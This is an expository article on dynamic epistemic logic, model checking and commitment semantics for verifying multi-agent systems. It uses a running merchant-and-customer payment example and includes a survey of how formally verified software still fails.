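# Dynamic epistemic logic and commitment semantics for verifying multi-agent systems

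## What is verified: agents, knowledge, commitments and guarantees

Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of formal logic that describes what agents know and how events, especially messages, change what they know. Commitment semantics defines the meaning of a message as the change it makes to what agents owe one another. Both apply to multi-agent systems, in which several programs, machines or people act in a shared environment and each has only part of the information. Verifying such a system means proving something about its behaviour, whereas testing only checks some cases. Many requirements on these systems involve both information and obligation, so verification often needs both theories.

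A small sale serves as the example throughout. A merchant has promised to deliver goods if a customer pays. The customer pays through a bank and in the same step sends the merchant a notice of payment, over a channel that sometimes loses messages. Suppose the notice is lost. The customer knows about the payment, but the merchant does not, and the customer cannot tell whether the merchant knows. The merchant now owes the goods, because the customer has met the condition of the promise, but does not know that it owes them.

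The merchant's promise to deliver if the customer pays is a commitment, which is an obligation that a debtor (the merchant) owes to a creditor (the customer). The condition, payment, is called the antecedent. What the debtor must then bring about, delivery, is called the consequent. A later section describes the life cycle of commitments, from creation to discharge or violation.

The two theories have separate origins. Modern epistemic logic is usually dated from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), according to *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015). The philosopher David Lewis (1969) and the economist Robert Aumann (1976) did early work on common knowledge, which everyone has and everyone knows everyone has. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s because designers of network protocols already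 said that a sender "knows" a packet arrived once it gets the acknowledgement. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990; first version 1984) defined this use of "knows" precisely. Jan Plaza published the first logic of public announcements in 1989, and Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki later extended the idea to events that look different to different agents, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Commitment semantics comes from speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied utterances, such as promises, that do something as well as report something. In the 1990s designers of languages for communication between programs borrowed the idea, but they defined many messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected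 that nobody outside a program can check its beliefs, and argued for defining messages by public commitments.

### Possible worlds and knowledge

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the model describes them. When the merchant looks for a notice, the sale has three possible worlds.

| World | Has the customer paid? | What the customer has to go on | What the merchant has to go on |
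|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | no | has not paid | no notice |
| Lost | yes | has paid | no notice |
| Arrived | yes | has paid | notice |

The merchant cannot tell Unpaid from Lost, because it gets no notice in either case. The customer cannot tell Lost from Arrived, because the merchant sends no receipt. A Kripke model records this with a set of worlds, a list of the basic facts that hold in each world, and a relation for each agent that links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. Each relation also links every world to itself.

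Write M, w ⊨ φ for "the formula φ is true at world w of the model M". The knowledge operator K_i, for an agent i, then has this definition:

M, w ⊨ K_i φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v that i cannot tell apart from w.

With m for the merchant and c for the customer, K_m *paid* is true at Arrived, because the merchant has the notice only in that world. It is false at Lost, where the merchant cannot rule out Unpaid. The operators also nest. K_c K_m *paid* means that the customer knows that the merchant knows of the payment. It is false in all three worlds, even at Arrived, where the customer cannot rule out Lost.

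Knowledge here means whatever follows from the information an agent holds, so it requires no inner life. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, points out that a designer can ascribe it to a ten-line program. Under this definition, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. The idealisation does no harm in the sale, but it matters a great deal in cryptography, because encryption can depend on an eavesdropper being unable to factor a large number it can see.

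Let E φ mean that everyone in the group knows φ. Then φ is common knowledge when E φ, E E φ, E E E φ and so on all hold. In a Kripke model, this means that φ holds at every world you can reach from the actual world by following any agents' links for any number of steps. From Arrived, the customer's link leads to Lost, and from Lost the merchant's link leads to Unpaid, where *paid* is false. So at Arrived both parties know of the payment, but it is not common knowledge. If the customer had paid in cash across a counter, the model would have only two worlds, paid and unpaid, with no link between them, and the payment would be common knowledge.

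A receipt from the merchant would tell the customer that the merchant knows, but the merchant could not be sure that the receipt had arrived. Each further message adds one level of knowledge and leaves the next uncertain. Halpern and Moses proved that if a channel may stop delivering at any point, and an agent that hears nothing must consider it possible that none of its own messages arrived, then messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. The proof removes messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive. Some agent in the group other than the recipient has the same information whether or not that message arrived, and whether a fact is common knowledge can depend only on information that every member of the group has. Removing the message therefore doesn't change what is common knowledge, and the same argument applies to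 each earlier message until none remain.

This result rules out any protocol that guarantees simultaneous action over such a channel, for example between two generals who will attack only if each is certain that the other is attacking too. A sale is less demanding, because the merchant needs only K_m *paid* to deliver safely.

### Local states and interpreted systems

Someone who draws a Kripke model by hand has to decide which worlds each agent cannot tell apart, and can get it wrong. Interpreted systems derive this from a description of how the agents work. Raimondi's *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* lays out the standard construction compactly. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol (which actions the agent may take in which local state) and a rule for how its local state changes. A local state is all the information the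 agent holds at a moment. A global state combines one local state for each agent, often with one for the environment, which can hold such things as messages in transit. Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its local state is the same in both.

In the sale, the customer's local state is either "has not paid" or "has paid", and the merchant's is either "no notice" or "notice". Of the four combinations, the system never reaches the one in which the merchant has a notice but the customer has not paid, because this channel loses messages but does not forge them. The other three are the worlds in the table, and comparing local states gives the same links as before. The definition is still commonly used. For example, *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies it to protocols by which a group of computers agrees on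 a value.

The modeller must also choose how much of the past an agent's local state records, and this choice affects what the agent knows. If the merchant's program deletes each notice after reading it and returns to its earlier local state, then by the definition it no longer knows that the customer has paid. If the local state contains the whole history of messages, the merchant never forgets. Jamroga and Penczek describe both readings in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*. They also remark that the person who builds such a model usually takes the position of an all-seeing outside observer. The model therefore represents the agents' uncertainty but not the observer's own.

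### Time and model checking

Promises are about the future, so the model also needs time. We add a fourth global state, Delivered, in which the merchant has handed the goods to a carrier. We count this as delivery, so the customer's local state does not change. The system starts at Unpaid. It stays there unless the customer pays, in which case it moves to Arrived if the payment notice gets through and to Lost if it does not. Lost leads only back to itself, since this customer sends the notice once. Arrived leads to Delivered, which leads only back to itself. A run is one complete history of the system, such as Unpaid, Arrived, then Delivered forever.

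The branching-time logic CTL (computation tree logic) describes the runs that are possible from a given state. Adding the knowledge operators turns it into CTLK. Four combinations of symbols will be enough:

- AG φ: on every run from here, φ holds at every moment. AG(*delivered* → K_m *paid*) means that the merchant never delivers without knowing of the payment, and it is true at Unpaid.
- AF φ: on every run from here, φ holds at some moment. AF *delivered* is true at Arrived, where delivery is the next step, and false at Lost.
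- EF φ: on at least one run from here, φ holds at some moment. EF *delivered* is true at Unpaid, because the notice may get through.
- E(φ U ψ): on at least one run from here, ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it. E(¬K_m *paid* U *delivered*) means that the merchant could stay ignorant of the payment right up to delivery, and it is false at Unpaid.

Model checking is deciding by algorithm whether a given model satisfies a given formula. *Symbolic model checking for temporal-epistemic logic*, by Lomuscio and Penczek, describes it as coding the system as a model M and the required property as a formula φ, then finding out whether M ⊨ φ, that is, whether φ is true where the system starts. Take the requirement that the merchant always delivers eventually once the customer has paid, AG(*paid* → AF *delivered*). The algorithm computes the set of states at which each subformula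 is true, starting with the innermost. *Delivered* is true at one state, Delivered. AF *delivered* is true there and at any state whose successors are all already in the set. This adds only Arrived, because Lost leads to itself and Unpaid can lead to Lost. So *paid* → AF *delivered* fails only at Lost. The system can get from Unpaid to Lost, so the whole formula is false at the start, and the run Unpaid, Lost, Lost, … is the counterexample.

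Changing the merchant's protocol alone cannot fix this if the merchant must also never deliver unpaid goods. The reason is Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle: if a fact is necessary for an action, then knowing that fact is necessary too. In Moses's example, a cash machine that may pay out only to customers in credit has to turn away even a customer with plenty of money when its line to the bank is down. Similarly, the merchant's local state is the same at Lost as at Unpaid, so a protocol that allows delivery at Lost also allows it at Unpaid.

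The requirement holds if the customer keeps resending the notice and the model includes only runs in which the channel delivers at least one copy. The proof then depends on this assumption about the channel. If somebody cuts the cable, the goods will not arrive, even though the proof is still valid.

### What a guarantee is, and how it fails

A guarantee is a statement proved of every run of a model of the system. It differs from a test result, which covers only some runs, and from a formula such as EF *delivered*, which would be true even of a merchant who delivers one order in a million. The proof applies only to the model, so a guarantee can fail in the world if the model does not match the system. It can also fail if the formula does not express what people wanted or if the check itself went wrong.

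The best evidence on how often each of these happens comes from software with machine-checked proofs rather than from the logic of knowledge. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems by code review and testing and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. More than eight months of work, which included checking the verified protocols, found no bugs in the protocols themselves. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the results suggest that the proofs kept bugs out of the protocols and that the problems lay in the parts the proofs relied on.

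A wrong formula can be hard to notice, because the checker reports success. AG(*delivered* → *paid*) seems to protect the merchant, but it also holds if the merchant never delivers anything. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial bugs in the specifications of code that had already passed verification. Vacuity detection, an automatic test for conditions that the program can never reach, caught some of them. A formula can also contain a mistake. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in open dispute with the developer of the cryptographic library concerned, found a wrong rounding constant in the library's mathematical specification of one decompression step, so code proved to match that specification would compute the wrong function.

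Each of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer is a case of a wrong model, in which the unverified code behaved differently from what the proof assumed. One is close to the payment example. A data store called Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can drop packets, so a single lost packet could keep an update from ever becoming visible to clients of the receiving server. More recent cases look similar. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs. Over 105 million executions, the program's own code showed no memory errors, but the runtime beneath it, which the proof assumed was correct, had a buffer overflow. The testing also found a denial-of-service bug, which was a gap in the formula because nobody had specified the property it broke. *Verification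 Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), an account from Symbolic Software's side of the same dispute, reports that nine of thirteen vulnerabilities in two partly verified libraries were in code that no proof covered.

Errors in the check are the rarest of the three in these reports, but they undermine everything that depends on the tool. Fonseca and colleagues found three tool bugs. Two of them, both in the framework for a system called IronFleet, could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. Incompatible libraries triggered one, and an operating-system signal arriving during verification triggered the other.

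## Modelling what agents know and how messages change it

A Kripke model describes what agents know at one moment. Dynamic epistemic logic adds a way to compute the next model from the current one and a description of the message, so the modeller need not redraw the worlds and links by hand after every step. The method first covered the simplest kind of message, one that everybody hears, and later also covered messages that may get lost.

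### Public announcements

A public announcement is a true statement that all agents hear together. Plaza (1989), in *Logics of public communications*, modelled its effect by deleting every world in which the statement is false. The remaining worlds keep their basic facts and their links to one another.

Before any notice is sent in the sale example, there are two worlds, Paid and Unpaid, and only the customer can tell them apart. If the two parties are in the same room and the customer truthfully says "I have paid", we delete Unpaid. Only one world remains, so the payment is common knowledge. In *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009) compare this step to conditioning in probability theory, where we learn that an event has happened and discard every outcome outside it.

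Write M|φ for the model that remains after the deletion. The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ:

M, w ⊨ [φ]ψ if and only if M, w ⊨ φ implies M|φ, w ⊨ ψ.

If φ is false at w, nobody can truthfully announce it there, so [φ]ψ counts as true. Plaza's operator φ + ψ is the same except that it also requires φ to be true.

Plaza also assumed that speakers announce only what they know. An announcement of φ by agent i then deletes every world where K_i φ is false, which can include worlds where φ is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two players, Ann and Bob, each hold a red or a white card and see only their own. Ann says "We do not both have white cards." The truth of this statement rules out one of the four possible deals. But Ann can know it only if her own card is red, so her announcement rules out two. A modeller who updates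 only on the statement's truth will underestimate what Bob learns.

### Reduction axioms

Four equivalences let us calculate with announcements without drawing any models. Here p stands for a basic fact.

- [φ]p ↔ (φ → p)
- [φ]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[φ]ψ)
- [φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([φ]ψ ∧ [φ]χ)
- [φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [φ]ψ)

The equivalence for K_i is the reduction axiom for knowledge. Agent i will know ψ after φ is announced if and only if, supposing φ is true, i already knows that ψ would hold after the announcement. For example, [*paid*]K_m *paid* is equivalent to *paid* → K_m [*paid*]*paid*, which is equivalent to *paid* → K_m (*paid* → *paid*). The merchant knows every tautology, so the formula is true in every model. This means that the merchant knows of the payment after it is publicly announced.

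The equivalences move the announcement operator further inside the formula until it disappears. Every formula with announcements therefore has an equivalent without them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains, though the new formula may be much longer. Plaza used this translation to prove that the logic is complete (its axioms suffice to derive every valid formula) and decidable. The translation does not extend to common knowledge. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) proved that adding announcements to a language with common knowledge lets it express things it otherwise could not.

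### Announcements that make themselves false

A true announcement can become false once everyone has heard it. Suppose the customer tells the merchant, "I have paid, and you don't know it." This sentence, *paid* ∧ ¬K_m *paid* in symbols, is true at Paid in the two-world model. The announcement deletes Unpaid, so the merchant now knows of the payment and the sentence is false. Philosophers call sentences of this form Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore, who observed that nobody can sincerely assert one about themselves.

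A protocol designer therefore cannot assume that sending φ gives the receiver knowledge of φ. Plaza proved that the assumption is safe for the large class of formulas in which no knowledge operator stands under a negation. If such a formula is true, it stays true after any truthful announcement, because deleting worlds can only remove counterexamples to knowledge. K_m *paid* and K_c K_m *paid* both belong to this class. Requirements that someone stay ignorant, such as secrecy requirements, are outside it, so a designer has to check them again after each message.

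### Event models and product update

Plaza's method deletes worlds, which gives every agent the same new information. It therefore cannot handle the merchant's notice, because the customer does not see whether it arrives. Baltag, Moss and Solecki solved this in 1998 by treating uncertainty about events in the same way as uncertainty about facts. An event model has a set of events, a relation for each agent that links the events the agent cannot tell apart, and a precondition pre(e) for each event e, which is a formula that must be true for e to happen.

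Product update combines a Kripke model M with an event model E as follows:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which M, w ⊨ pre(e).
- Agent i cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) if and only if i cannot tell w from v and cannot tell e from f.
- A basic fact is true at (w, e) if and only if it is true at w.

A public announcement of φ is the special case with a single event whose precondition is φ.

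For the sale, start again from Paid and Unpaid. The event model has two events. "The notice arrives" has the precondition *paid*, since the channel does not forge notices. "Nothing arrives" has no precondition, since it can happen whether or not the customer has paid. The merchant can tell the two events apart and the customer cannot. Of the four pairs, the precondition rules out the one in which a notice arrives at Unpaid. Three worlds remain:

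- Arrived is the pair (Paid, the notice arrives).
- Lost is the pair (Paid, nothing arrives).
- Unpaid is the pair (Unpaid, nothing arrives).

The customer cannot tell Arrived from Lost, because both come from the same earlier world through events the customer cannot tell apart. The merchant cannot tell Lost from Unpaid, because it received nothing in either case and could not tell Paid from Unpaid before. There are no other links between different worlds. This is the model the previous section drew by hand, so at Arrived the merchant again knows of the payment, but the customer does not know that the merchant knows.

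The product deletes the impossible pair, so the modeller doesn't need to specify in the event model that a customer who has not paid knows that no notice can arrive. The modeller can therefore write an event model once and apply it in many different situations.

Events also have a reduction axiom, which Baltag and colleagues call the Action-Knowledge axiom. The formula [E, e]ψ means that if e can happen, ψ holds afterwards. By the axiom, [E, e]K_i φ is true exactly when, if pre(e) is true, K_i [E, f]φ is true for every event f that i cannot tell from e. It follows that K_c K_m *paid* is false after the notice arrives. The customer cannot rule out that nothing arrived, so for K_c K_m *paid* to be true, the customer would have to know beforehand that the merchant would know of the payment even if nothing arrived. But if nothing arrived, the merchant would know of the payment only if it had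 known before, and it had not.

One precondition represents the lossy channel in this calculation. If both parties know that the channel is perfect, the event "nothing arrives" has the precondition ¬*paid*, because it can happen only when the customer has not paid. The product then has two worlds with no link between them, so a single notice makes the payment common knowledge. Preconditions of this kind deserve close review because they contain the model's assumptions about the network.

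### The chain of lost messages

Now let the merchant reply with a receipt, which can also get lost. "The receipt arrives" has the precondition K_m *paid*, and "nothing arrives" has none. This time the customer can tell the events apart and the merchant cannot. Only Arrived satisfies the precondition, so it splits in two and the other worlds continue as before:

Unpaid —merchant— Lost —customer— Receipt lost —merchant— Receipt arrived

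Each line is labelled with the agent who cannot tell apart the two worlds it connects. At the world Receipt arrived, K_c K_m *paid* is true because no customer line connects that world to another. K_m K_c K_m *paid* is false there because the merchant cannot rule out that the receipt got lost.

Further acknowledgements follow the same pattern. Each party sends the next message only if the previous one reached it, and this precondition holds only in the world at the right-hand end of the chain. Product update therefore copies every world once, with "nothing arrives", and copies the end world a second time, with "the message arrives". The receiver can tell the two copies of the end world apart but the sender cannot, so the new world has exactly one link, to the other copy. Each message adds one world, and n messages give n + 2 worlds.

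| Messages, all delivered | Worlds | Deepest new knowledge at the end of the chain | Still false there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none | K_m *paid* |
| 1 | 3 | K_m *paid* | K_c K_m *paid* |
| 2 | 4 | K_c K_m *paid* | K_m K_c K_m *paid* |
| 3 | 5 | K_m K_c K_m *paid* | K_c K_m K_c K_m *paid* |

The end of the chain is n + 1 links from Unpaid, where *paid* is false, so the payment never becomes common knowledge, however many messages get through. The theorem of Halpern and Moses covers every protocol over such a channel. This calculation covers only one exchange, but it shows how much knowledge each message adds. A merchant who only has to know about the payment before delivering needs one message to arrive, and a customer who wants to know that the merchant knows needs two.

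### Choices the modeller has to make

The logic computes the consequences of an event model but doesn't help the modeller decide whether the event model is right. The hardest part of building one is usually specifying what each agent observes. Baltag and colleagues illustrate this with three children, A, B and C, who can see whether the others' faces are dirty but not their own. A and B tell each other that they do not know whether they are dirty. If C hears this too, the event model needs only one event. If C is asleep and suspects nothing, it needs two. If C only pretends to sleep and suspects a conversation, while A and B believe C is asleep, it needs four, and the product turns a seven-world model into one with 24 worlds. If C wakes up and all three can see that C is suspicious, it needs five.

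Baltag and colleagues report that they arrived at their model of the last case after several attempts. They also describe an intuition that the model shows to be false, namely that after the conversation it should be common knowledge that C suspects A of knowing that his own face is dirty. It is false because C considers it possible that all three are dirty, and in that case the conversation would have taught A nothing about his own face. If specialists found it hard to model three children correctly, a model of a payment system with banks, couriers and eavesdroppers deserves some suspicion. A good precaution is to compute a few of the model's consequences and check them against answers known in advance.

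The modeller must also decide whether events change facts. Under the definition above, events change only information, but Baltag and colleagues sketch an extension in which an event can give basic facts new values. To model the payment itself with this extension, we start from a single world where the customer has not paid and use three events: the customer pays and the notice arrives, the customer pays and the notice gets lost, or the customer does not pay. The first two make *paid* true, and the customer cannot tell them apart. The merchant cannot tell a lost notice from no payment. The product of this single update is the same three-world model as before.

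In the basic logic, an agent who knows a basic fact never stops knowing it, but this no longer holds once facts can change. Suppose the bank can reverse a payment without telling the merchant. The merchant cannot tell a day with a reversal from a day without one, so K_m *paid* becomes false as soon as a reversal is possible, even if none takes place. A merchant that must know of the payment before delivering can therefore deliver only before a reversal becomes possible or after the bank confirms that the payment is final.

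Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss advise treating an opponent as a perfect reasoner, since a strategy should work however clever the opponent is, but not assuming the same of yourself or your allies. In verification, logical omniscience is therefore a cautious assumption when the requirement is that an eavesdropper should *not* know something, but a risky one when the requirement depends on the merchant working something out.

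### Belief, and what false messages do to it

So far we have modelled only knowledge, which is always true. A merchant can also be wrong, so to model belief we replace the links with arrows. An arrow for agent i from w to v means that at w, agent i considers v possible. B_i φ ("i believes φ") is true at w if φ is true at every world that i's arrows from w lead to. An agent may now fail to consider the actual world possible, so its beliefs can be false. The definition of product update stays the same, with arrows in place of links.

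Suppose a dishonest customer sends a notice of payment without having paid. The event model has an honest notice, with precondition *paid*, and a false notice, with precondition ¬*paid*. When the false notice arrives, the merchant considers only the honest one possible. In the product, the actual world combines Unpaid with the false notice, and the merchant's only arrow from it leads to the world that combines Paid with the honest notice. The model thus represents the merchant's false belief that the customer has paid.

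The problem arises when the two parties look at the bank statement together and see no payment. We treat this as a public announcement of ¬*paid*, which deletes the only world the merchant considered possible and leaves the merchant with no arrows. An agent believes whatever is true at every world its arrows reach, so the merchant now believes every formula, including that the customer has paid and that the customer has not. This is like conditioning on an event that had probability zero.

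Baltag and colleagues found the same anomaly in the sleeping child example. A and B secretly tell each other what they need to know, then truthfully announce that they know whether they are dirty. C, who thought that no conversation had taken place, is left with no possible worlds. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld used another form of update, in which agents accept what they hear whether or not it is true. This does not remove the anomaly, because a merchant who is certain of one thing and accepts the opposite still loses every arrow.

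The collapse can also mislead a verifier. Suppose the merchant must never deliver unless it believes that the customer has paid. A merchant with no possible worlds believes everything, so it meets this requirement whatever it does. Anyone who checks requirements about belief should therefore also check that every agent always has at least one possible world.

One repair is to keep the worlds that an agent has ruled out and rank them. In a plausibility model, each agent orders the worlds from most to least plausible and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. The deceived merchant ranks Paid above Unpaid. When the bank statement arrives, Unpaid moves to the top but Paid is not deleted, so the merchant changes its mind without contradiction. However, the modeller has to supply the ranking, and an agent still cannot come to believe everything it hears. For example, an agent cannot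 accept "you have received the payment but do not believe it" and go on believing it.

Plausibility models require the modeller to decide in advance how each agent would react to a surprise. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, ask how far revision can get with an ordinary Kripke model and no ranking. They begin with the AGM postulates, eight conditions on rational changes of belief by a single agent, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. Thielscher and Son restate them for a Kripke model of several agents in which one agent, a, comes to believe a formula φ about basic facts. Three of the restated conditions matter most for the sale:

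- Success: afterwards, a believes φ.
- Consistency: unless φ contradicts itself, a's new beliefs are consistent, and nobody else's beliefs become inconsistent.
- Vacuity: if a did not already believe ¬φ, then a keeps its beliefs about facts and adds φ and whatever follows from it.

Simply removing agent a's arrows to worlds where φ is false satisfies Vacuity but violates Consistency, as in the example of the deceived merchant. Thielscher and Son compare three operators that avoid this problem.

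Full-meet revision cuts the arrows if φ is compatible with what a believes. Otherwise it replaces the model with one in which every agent believes only logical truths, then adds a's new belief. It provably satisfies all the AGM conditions, but the result is absurd. When the merchant learns from the bank that a payment has bounced, the customer loses every belief about facts, including which goods are on order. Full-meet revision also violates a condition on repeated revision, that a belief should leave no trace once a later one contradicts it. If the merchant hears that a good payment has bounced and then that the report was a mistake, everyone's earlier beliefs are still gone.

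The other two operators, *ev* and *rb*, use event models and do not change other agents' beliefs about facts. If φ is compatible with a's beliefs, *ev* cuts arrows. Otherwise, it changes each world that a considers possible just enough to make φ true. The operator *rb* always makes this change. Thielscher and Son state as theorems that both operators satisfy the AGM conditions and that *rb* also satisfies the conditions on repeated revision, provided that the rule for changing a single world is well behaved.

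A small case seems to contradict the theorem about *rb*. Suppose the merchant does not know whether the customer has paid, but believes that the payment and the delivery address always come together. It considers two worlds possible, one with both and one with neither. When it learns of the payment, it should conclude by Vacuity that it has the address. But *rb* turns the world with neither into one with a payment and no address, so the merchant cannot draw that conclusion.

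The operator *ev* passes this test but has a similar problem when the new information contradicts an old belief. Suppose the merchant believes that the customer has not paid, and that the order is either both confirmed and addressed or neither. If it learns of the payment and then removes its arrows to worlds where the order is unconfirmed, it concludes that there is an address. If it learns of the payment and the confirmation at once, *ev* leaves it unsure whether there is an address, which violates another AGM condition, subexpansion. Both operators change worlds one at a time, so they can lose an agent's beliefs about how facts are related. In their closing discussion, Thielscher and Son say that full-meet and an event-based operator satisfy most but not all of the conditions.

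The new conditions also cover only beliefs about facts. It is still an open question what the merchant should believe about the customer's beliefs after a surprise, and the difficulty in the lost-message example lies entirely in beliefs about beliefs.

### Comparison with interpreted systems

Interpreted systems, which the previous section introduced, lead to the same three worlds. In dynamic epistemic logic, the modeller states which events each agent can tell apart, whereas in an interpreted system this follows from the agents' local states. An event model can therefore let the merchant distinguish two events that its program records identically, and nothing in the logic will reveal the error. An interpreted system avoids this error, but the modeller has to describe the whole protocol first, including everything the agents might do later.

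Event models are usually easier for a short exchange with unusual patterns of secrecy or suspicion, because the modeller can inspect each message separately as a small object and need not specify what happens afterwards. They are less suited to endless protocols. Basic dynamic epistemic logic has no temporal operators, as *Asynchronous Announcements* (2017) points out, so a formula can describe what holds after the notice and the receipt, but it cannot state that the merchant will *eventually* learn of the payment if the customer keeps trying. Each further attempt also needs another update, which usually makes the model larger because product update keeps track of everything the agents have observed.

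*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) describes a repeating version of the problem. A sender transmits one bit over a lossy channel and repeats until it knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver sends acknowledgements over another lossy channel until it knows that the sender knows this. Eight global states cover every run, however many attempts it takes. The receiver can see whether the bit has arrived but not whether an acknowledgement has, so it never gains the knowledge it needs to stop. A model checker can find this by searching the eight states, whereas a chain of updates would show it only for the rounds computed.

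Programs that test for knowledge are circular in interpreted systems, because what an agent knows depends on which states the system can reach, and which states it can reach depends on what the agent knows. Knapp and colleagues give an example in which an agent cannot see a number x that starts at 0. If the agent knows that x is not 1, it may set x to 3. If it knows that x is not 3, it may set x to 1. The program does not determine whether x can become 3 and never 1, or 1 and never 3, since both readings are consistent. A program has only one reading if every agent can always work out the time from its local state, though some programs without this property also have only one. Dynamic epistemic logic avoids the circularity because each update uses only the knowledge that agents had before it.

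Translation results show how much the two approaches share. *Merging frameworks for interaction*, by Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Eric Pacuit, characterises the temporal models that product updates can generate. Three of the conditions are perfect recall, no miracles and bisimulation invariance. The first two follow directly from how the product defines links. Perfect recall means that if an agent can tell two histories apart now, it can still tell them apart after any further events. No miracles means that an agent that cannot tell two histories apart starts to do so only if it observes events that it can tell apart. Bisimulation invariance means, roughly, that whether an event can happen depends only on the facts and on what the agents know.

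So some interpreted systems have no equivalent in product updates. One example is the previous section's system with the forgetful merchant, whose program deletes each notice after reading it and so violates perfect recall. Verifying agents with limited memory requires an interpreted system or a richer kind of update.

*Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan, 2011) shows how to take a formula of dynamic epistemic logic and a Kripke model with a designated actual world, and construct an interpreted system in which a translation of the formula is true. A verifier can therefore write a requirement with event models and check it with a tool built for temporal logic. Because the construction depends on the formula, a new requirement may need a new system.

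The translation by van Benthem and colleagues also assumes synchronicity, meaning that every agent always knows how many events have taken place. Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel (2011), in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, argue that this assumption comes from the translation, not the logic, and give another translation without it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a model without synchronicity, two clock ticks have passed, but an agent cannot tell whether it was one or two.

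This issue already arises in the sale, where the event "nothing arrives" makes sense if the merchant stops waiting after a deadline. Without a deadline, a merchant with an empty inbox cannot tell a lost notice from one that is still on its way. This does not affect the requirement that the merchant know of the payment before delivering, because the merchant lacks that knowledge either way. But to verify a requirement that the merchant cancel the order once the notice is late, the modeller has to represent clocks and delays explicitly.

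## Writing down what agents owe each other

The models so far describe who knows about the payment, but not what the merchant owes, which depends on what its message "I will deliver if you pay" meant. The first languages for communication between programs defined messages by the sender's mental state. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) grew out of a US defence research project in the late 1980s. FIPA ACL, from the standards body Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, followed in 1997. Under such a definition, a program may inform another of a fact only if it believes the fact. Arcol, the France Télécom language behind the FIPA standard, also required the sender to believe that the receiver did not already believe the fact. A merchant using Arcol therefore could not close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price.

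### Why outsiders cannot check beliefs

Suppose the merchant's program announces that the goods are in stock when they are not. The program kept the rules if it believed the announcement and broke them if it did not, but the customer cannot tell which. Singh raises this practical objection to such definitions in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, adding that even full knowledge of how a program works does not settle which beliefs it has. Singh's philosophical objection is that communication is public, so its meaning should not rest on something private. For example, a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the bidder had in mind.

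Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, worked out what it would take to check a definition of this kind. If "inform φ" requires the sender to believe φ, somebody has to prove that the program believes φ whenever it sends the message. That would be ordinary program verification, except that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of the FIPA kind to a program. Wooldridge therefore replaced belief with knowledge, defined by sameness of local state as in interpreted systems. Write do_i(a) for "agent i performs action a". The rule for informing agent j is then:

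do_i(inform_{i,j} φ) → K_i φ

A program may ask whether φ is true only if it knows neither φ nor ¬φ, and may commit to an action only if it knows that it will perform the action in time. Wooldridge's example is a short program that sets x to 5, commits to not announcing "x is greater than 6" until x is 7, counts upwards and then makes the announcement. The program knows the value of x because x is part of its local state, and it is then routine to prove that the program follows the rules.

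A semantics based on inner states can be verified if those states are defined in terms of the program. But the proof needs the program, which a customer dealing with a stranger's software does not have. The rule for commitments is also very strict. A program passes only if it performs every promised action in time on every run, so a merchant that might run out of stock can never properly promise delivery. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives messages a formal semantics within a single agent programming language. This helps if all the developers use that language, which nobody can require in an open market.

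### Singh's four criteria

Singh's alternative is to define a message by the commitments it creates, which anyone who sees the messages can record. Singh sets four criteria for a good definition:

- Formal: it is precise enough to guide programmers and support proofs.
- Declarative: it describes what a message brings about, not a procedure to follow.
- Verifiable: it is possible to determine whether an agent is acting in accordance with it.
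- Meaningful: it treats a message as more than an arbitrary token with a place in a sequence.

Descriptions in English fail the first criterion, and definitions by belief fail the third. A finite-state machine, which is a diagram of stages with the messages allowed at each, fails the second and fourth. Renaming every message in it would change nothing. In 2015, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues still compared proposals using Singh's criteria and three others, in *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*.

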